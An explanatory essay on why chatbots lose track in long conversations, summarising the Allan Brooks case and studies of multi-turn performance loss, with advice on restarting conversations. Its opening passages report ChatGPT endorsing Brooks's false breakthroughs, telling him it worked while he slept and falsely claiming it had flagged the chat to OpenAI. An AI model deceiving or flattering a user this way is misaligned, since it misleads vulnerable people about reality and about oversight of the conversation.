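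Other signs took less knowledge to spot. ChatGPT claimed it could keep working while Brooks slept, which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found in the transcript that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Nolan 2025, in the Chinese edition of a Fortune article). Anyone who knew how the product worked could have recognised both claims as false. A friend could also have tested the supposed code-breaking by encrypting a short message and asking Brooks to decrypt it. A successful decryption would have been exoteric in Goldman's terms, even though the mathematics behind it was esoteric.

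With ChatGPT's encouragement, Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies for outside opinions. Only one person replied, a mathematician at an American federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that the silence still began to weaken his certainty. He asked ChatGPT again whether he might have been misled, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the project to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he confronted ChatGPT, it eventually said that none of it was real.

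Fifty reassurances from one program, like the agreement of Goldman's disciples, were worth little more than one.

### A different model, or only a fresh start?

Brooks changed both the model and the context when he turned to Gemini, so we can't tell from his experience alone which change helped. To try to separate the two, the journalists gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation, each under 20 messages long, and had them write the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, treating his breakthroughs as real.

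Gemini therefore accepted the story when it had the conversation history and rejected it when it did not, although Brooks and the journalists may have used different versions of Gemini. The case is good evidence that the history mattered, but not that ChatGPT would have told Brooks the truth in a new conversation, because the article does not describe a test of ChatGPT with the same summary and no history.

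The way Brooks presented the story probably mattered too. He told Gemini all at once what he and ChatGPT had supposedly achieved, which made it clear how extraordinary the claims were. In the original conversation, each claim went only slightly further than the last, and ChatGPT had already endorsed the earlier ones.

Long conversations do not affect every model this way. In a study described by 404 Media, researchers simulated users who showed signs of delusion, and the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the conversations went on. Gemini was one of the two worst performers in that study, so Brooks's experience does not show that Gemini is the model to ask.

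### The same task, at once or in pieces

Ordinary requests can also go wrong in conversation, and for these researchers know the right answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete task instructions and split each into pieces. The tasks were to write a program, query a database, call software functions, solve a school mathematics problem, write a caption for a table, and summarise a set of documents.

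The researchers gave each task to 15 models in three ways: as the original instruction in one message, as a list of all its pieces in one message, and as pieces in separate messages. In the last case, another language model usually played the user, revealing at most one piece at a time. The researchers ran each version ten times per model, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Average performance fell by 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4o, for example, answered 94% of the mathematics problems correctly when given the full instructions and 68% when given them in pieces. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models given all the pieces at once in a list performed about 95% as well as with the original wording. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several messages.

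An average can fall because a model becomes unable to do some tasks, or because it does the same task well on one attempt and badly on the next. Laban and colleagues separated these using the ten scores for each instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100:

aptitude = 90th percentile score

unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

Aptitude measures how well the model does on its good attempts, and unreliability measures the gap between its good and bad attempts. The paper illustrates the difference with ten imaginary tasks, each attempted ten times.

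| Imaginary results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given at once: always right on nine tasks, never on one | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces: always right on six tasks, never on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces: right on six or seven attempts out of ten on nine tasks, never on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Both models in the lower two rows get 60% right, but trying again is pointless when the one in the middle row fails. With the one in the bottom row, two attempts would include at least one right answer 84% to 91% of the time on all but one task.

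The actual results were closer to the bottom row. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task. The models kept most of their ability, but whether they showed it depended on how the conversation went.

The simulated user revealed one detail at a time, which may have made the main experiment harder than real use. Real users often give several details together, and they can notice and correct a misunderstanding. But in a smaller experiment with two models, performance suffered even when the researchers split the task into only two messages. The main experiment was also easier than real use in some ways. The model could make several attempts, because each conversation ended as soon as it gave a right answer, and the user always supplied every detail it needed, which real users sometimes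 forget to do.

### Five hours of snowballs

One of the mathematics problems shows how an early answer can cause trouble. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. An early answer would be 60/20 = 3 hours. In the last message, the user says that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so he needs 60/12 = 5 hours.

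The calculation is easy for a model that answers only after the last message, but a model that has already answered "3 hours" has to recognise that the new fact undermines its answer and start again. If it keeps the three hours and only adjusts for some melting, it will get the problem wrong even though it can do every step of the arithmetic.

Laban and colleagues found that, in programming and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 31 when they first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the final fifth. This may be partly because a model with more information is both more likely to attempt an answer and more likely to be right. Still, an early answer usually contains guesses about details the user has not yet given, and those guesses stay in the conversation.

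Models also tended to patch their old answers instead of replacing them. In four of the tasks, final answers were 20% to 300% longer than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Even correct programs were 27% longer. On five of the six tasks, conversations with a model's shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with its longest, perhaps because longer replies have room for more assumptions.

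The models most easily lost information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message. By the eighth message, 20% of the models' citations were to the newest documents, while the documents from the second and third messages each received only 8%.

Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice did not solve the problem. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o became very consistent when it received the whole task at once, but its scores still varied by about 30 points when it received the task in pieces. A single different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

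### Why a recap recovers only part of the loss

A user who sees that a model has lost track may restate everything in the same conversation. Laban and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks, with the user either repeating all the earlier details in every new message or adding one complete recap at the end.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84 | 91 |
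| In pieces | 50 | 59 |
| In pieces, repeating the earlier details each time | 62 | 65 |
| In pieces, with a complete recap at the end | 67 | 77 |

The last message in the bottom row contains everything in the top row's message, but the model's input also includes the old conversation, with its own failed answers. That old text lowered GPT-4o's score from 91 to 77. A recap is well worth trying, but the same recap would probably work better in a new conversation.

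These figures also give a rough idea of how often starting again would help. GPT-4o failed on about 41 of every 100 tasks given in pieces over a conversation, and on about 9 of every 100 given all at once. If those 9 are among the 41, starting again would fix the other 32, or nearly four fifths of the failures. The final recap fixed about 18. The proportion would be lower for harder work, since GPT-4o could nearly always do these tasks when it had all the information.

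Not every long conversation needs a fresh start. In another test, the user gave two of the models a document to translate, two sentences at a time. The models did about as well as when they received the whole document at once, because new sentences did not change the translation of the old ones. Problems arise when a later detail changes the whole answer, as the melting does.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

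The chance of making at least one error grows with the number of steps in a task, even if every step is equally reliable. A model that gets 99% of steps right has only a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models also become less reliable at each step as a task goes on. Its experiments gave models the knowledge and the plan, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

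The damage seems to come more from particular replies by a model than from its replies as a whole. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took completed conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

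The researchers took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given all at once. In each, they replaced the earlier replies one at a time and let the conversation continue. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of the conversations, although most replacements made no difference. Some improvements were probably luck, since each conversation had about six replies to replace and so about six chances to come out better. But in a check on one model, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation.

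The small average gain also suggests that removing the model's replies is not enough. The user's requirements were still scattered over several messages, some of which may have made little sense without the replies they were answering. A good restart has to bring the requirements together as well as omit the old replies.

A long conversation can make a model perform worse even if it contains no mistakes. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding a sentence in a long document and using it to answer a question. The models performed worse as the surrounding text grew, even though the question stayed the same. Chroma works on software that retrieves information for AI systems, so it has some interest in showing that models struggle with long inputs, but the finding agrees with Anthropic's guidance to developers.

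Text that resembled the answer was especially harmful. One question was about the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the researchers added a sentence about advice from a college professor. Even one such sentence lowered performance. A long conversation can easily contain similar distractions, such as abandoned drafts, old prices and plans the user has dropped.

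*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found this problem in Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the user had changed a price several times, the model reported an old one because outdated figures in its earlier replies competed with the new one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tracked such changes better. Models can also miss a complete change of subject. *Beyond Continuity* tested ten models and found that only some of those that reason before answering, or follow instructions well, could accurately detect when a user had changed topic. Models with publicly available parameters often carried over irrelevant material even when the user signalled the change.

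Users can spot many of these faults without knowing the field. Someone who can't read a database query still knows which price is current, what they asked for and which ideas they rejected. If a reply uses the old price, omits a requirement or brings back a rejected idea, the user can tell that the model has lost track of the conversation.

### Newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the experiment with newer models, and the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

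A later test found much the same uneven pattern. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 of the tasks from the original experiment. The models got 91.7% right when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. The table shows results for four of the newer models.

| Percentage right, at once → in pieces | Mathematics | Programming | Database | Function calls |
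|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

Users can now give a model a programming task piece by piece fairly safely, possibly because developers have worked hard on coding assistants that hold long conversations. A user who has seen a model handle scattered programming instructions well could easily trust it too much with a database query.

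However, the database scores look a little suspicious. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% despite being very different sizes, so the way the test split or graded those requests may limit what any model can score.

Chen and colleagues also studied what happens when users consider a change and decide against it. For example, a user buying four bags for $300 suggests buying two instead, then keeps the original order, so the answer should still be $300. Rejected changes lowered accuracy by a further 8 percentage points, and the new errors often contained the rejected detail. Even when the whole exchange was in a single message, mentioning a rejected change reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

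The most capable models of late 2026 were not among those eight. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in conversations that required software tools, and its score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. This drop is much smaller, but some of it may be due to the grading rather than the conversation. The grading model was not given the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down correct answers that relied on them.

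### Misunderstanding or missing ability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account of these failures in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can still do the work but misunderstand what the user wants. In their view, answering early is reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and most users dislike endless questions. The trouble starts when the user adds another detail without correcting a wrong guess, and the model takes this as a sign that it guessed right.

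They express this as a product of two probabilities, added up over everything the user might mean:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The first probability on the right is about doing the task, and the second is about understanding the request. GPT-4o, for example, got 91% of tasks right when it had all the pieces in one message and 59% when they came separately. If it still got 91% right among the tasks it understood, and none right among those it misunderstood, it must have understood about 65% of the requests that came in pieces, since 0.91 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59.

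Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation leaves out information about what the particular user means. Many real conversations do leave this out, but the explanation doesn't fit Laban's experiment very well, because the user had stated every requirement by the last message, and models given the same pieces as a list usually understood them.

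Training has also closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught five models to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would if it had received everything at once. On school mathematics, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance. With a little more training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and function calls. The training required no information about individual users' habits.

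The two explanations lead to similar advice, though. Liu and colleagues improved results by adding a second program that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model answers. A user can do the same by hand by gathering the requirements and starting a new conversation.

### When to reset and when to replace

The Microsoft and Salesforce researchers who ran the original experiment advise users to start a new conversation if the current one is going badly. They also suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to the new conversation. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would encourage breaks during long sessions. A break may help the user think more clearly, but if they return to the same conversation, the model still has the same text. Nolan reports that Adler wants companies to go further and nudge users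 to start new chats.

These findings suggest a way to choose between starting a new conversation and changing advisor. The user puts all the current requirements in one message, sends it to the same model in a new conversation, and compares the answer with the old one. If the model now succeeds, the old conversation was probably the problem. If it fails again, it probably lacks either the competence or some information it needs. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested whether ordinary users can diagnose a failure this way.

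The comparison is easy when the user can check the result, for example by running a program. When the user can't, a different answer may be due only to the randomness in how models write. Asking in two new conversations helps to show whether randomness is the cause.

| What the two new answers look like | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass a check that the old answer failed | The old conversation caused the failure | Continue from one of the new conversations |
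| They agree with each other but not with the old answer | The old conversation influenced the answer | Prefer the new answer, but check it if the decision matters |
| They disagree with each other | The model is guessing, or the request is unclear | Look for a missing detail, then consider another advisor |
| Both repeat the old failure | The model lacks competence or information, or the summary is wrong | Check the summary, add the source material, then replace the advisor |

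New answers can agree and still be wrong, since some errors recur after a reset and different models may share them. But a user who knows that an error doesn't come from the conversation can stop rewording the request and look for a better source.

A faulty summary makes the test unreliable. If a model leaves out the melting when it summarises the snowball problem, a fresh model will do the arithmetic correctly but still get the wrong answer, 3 hours. The user might then conclude that the model can't do the arithmetic. A summary can also present the old model's guesses as requirements. Copying the user's own messages into a list is safer than relying on the model's account of them, and is close to what Laban and colleagues did when they put all the pieces in one message. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to leave out rejected ideas than to explain that they no longer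 apply.

For a claim such as Brooks's, the user should ask in the new message whether the claim is true. If the user asks the model to develop the theory further, the model may accept the theory as a starting point. The user may also need to turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which was on by default when Brooks used it.

Starting again can take time, because the user may need to collect documents, corrections and decisions from the old conversation. It is most worthwhile when the answer depends on many details together and the user has changed some of them. It helps less with a series of separate questions, or with a translation that continues from one paragraph to the next. But a change of subject is a good time to start again, since the old text is unlikely to help and may interfere with the new answers.

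Starting a new conversation won't supply information the model lacks. *Hy-MultiTurn* describes a user with a cat who wanted advice about flowers. Grok 4.5 took the cat into account and identified lilies as poisonous to it, but recommended other flowers that were also poisonous. It hadn't lost track of the conversation, so if it lacked information about the other flowers, asking again would probably produce another dangerous list. The user would do better to check each flower against a reliable list of poisonous plants or ask a vet.
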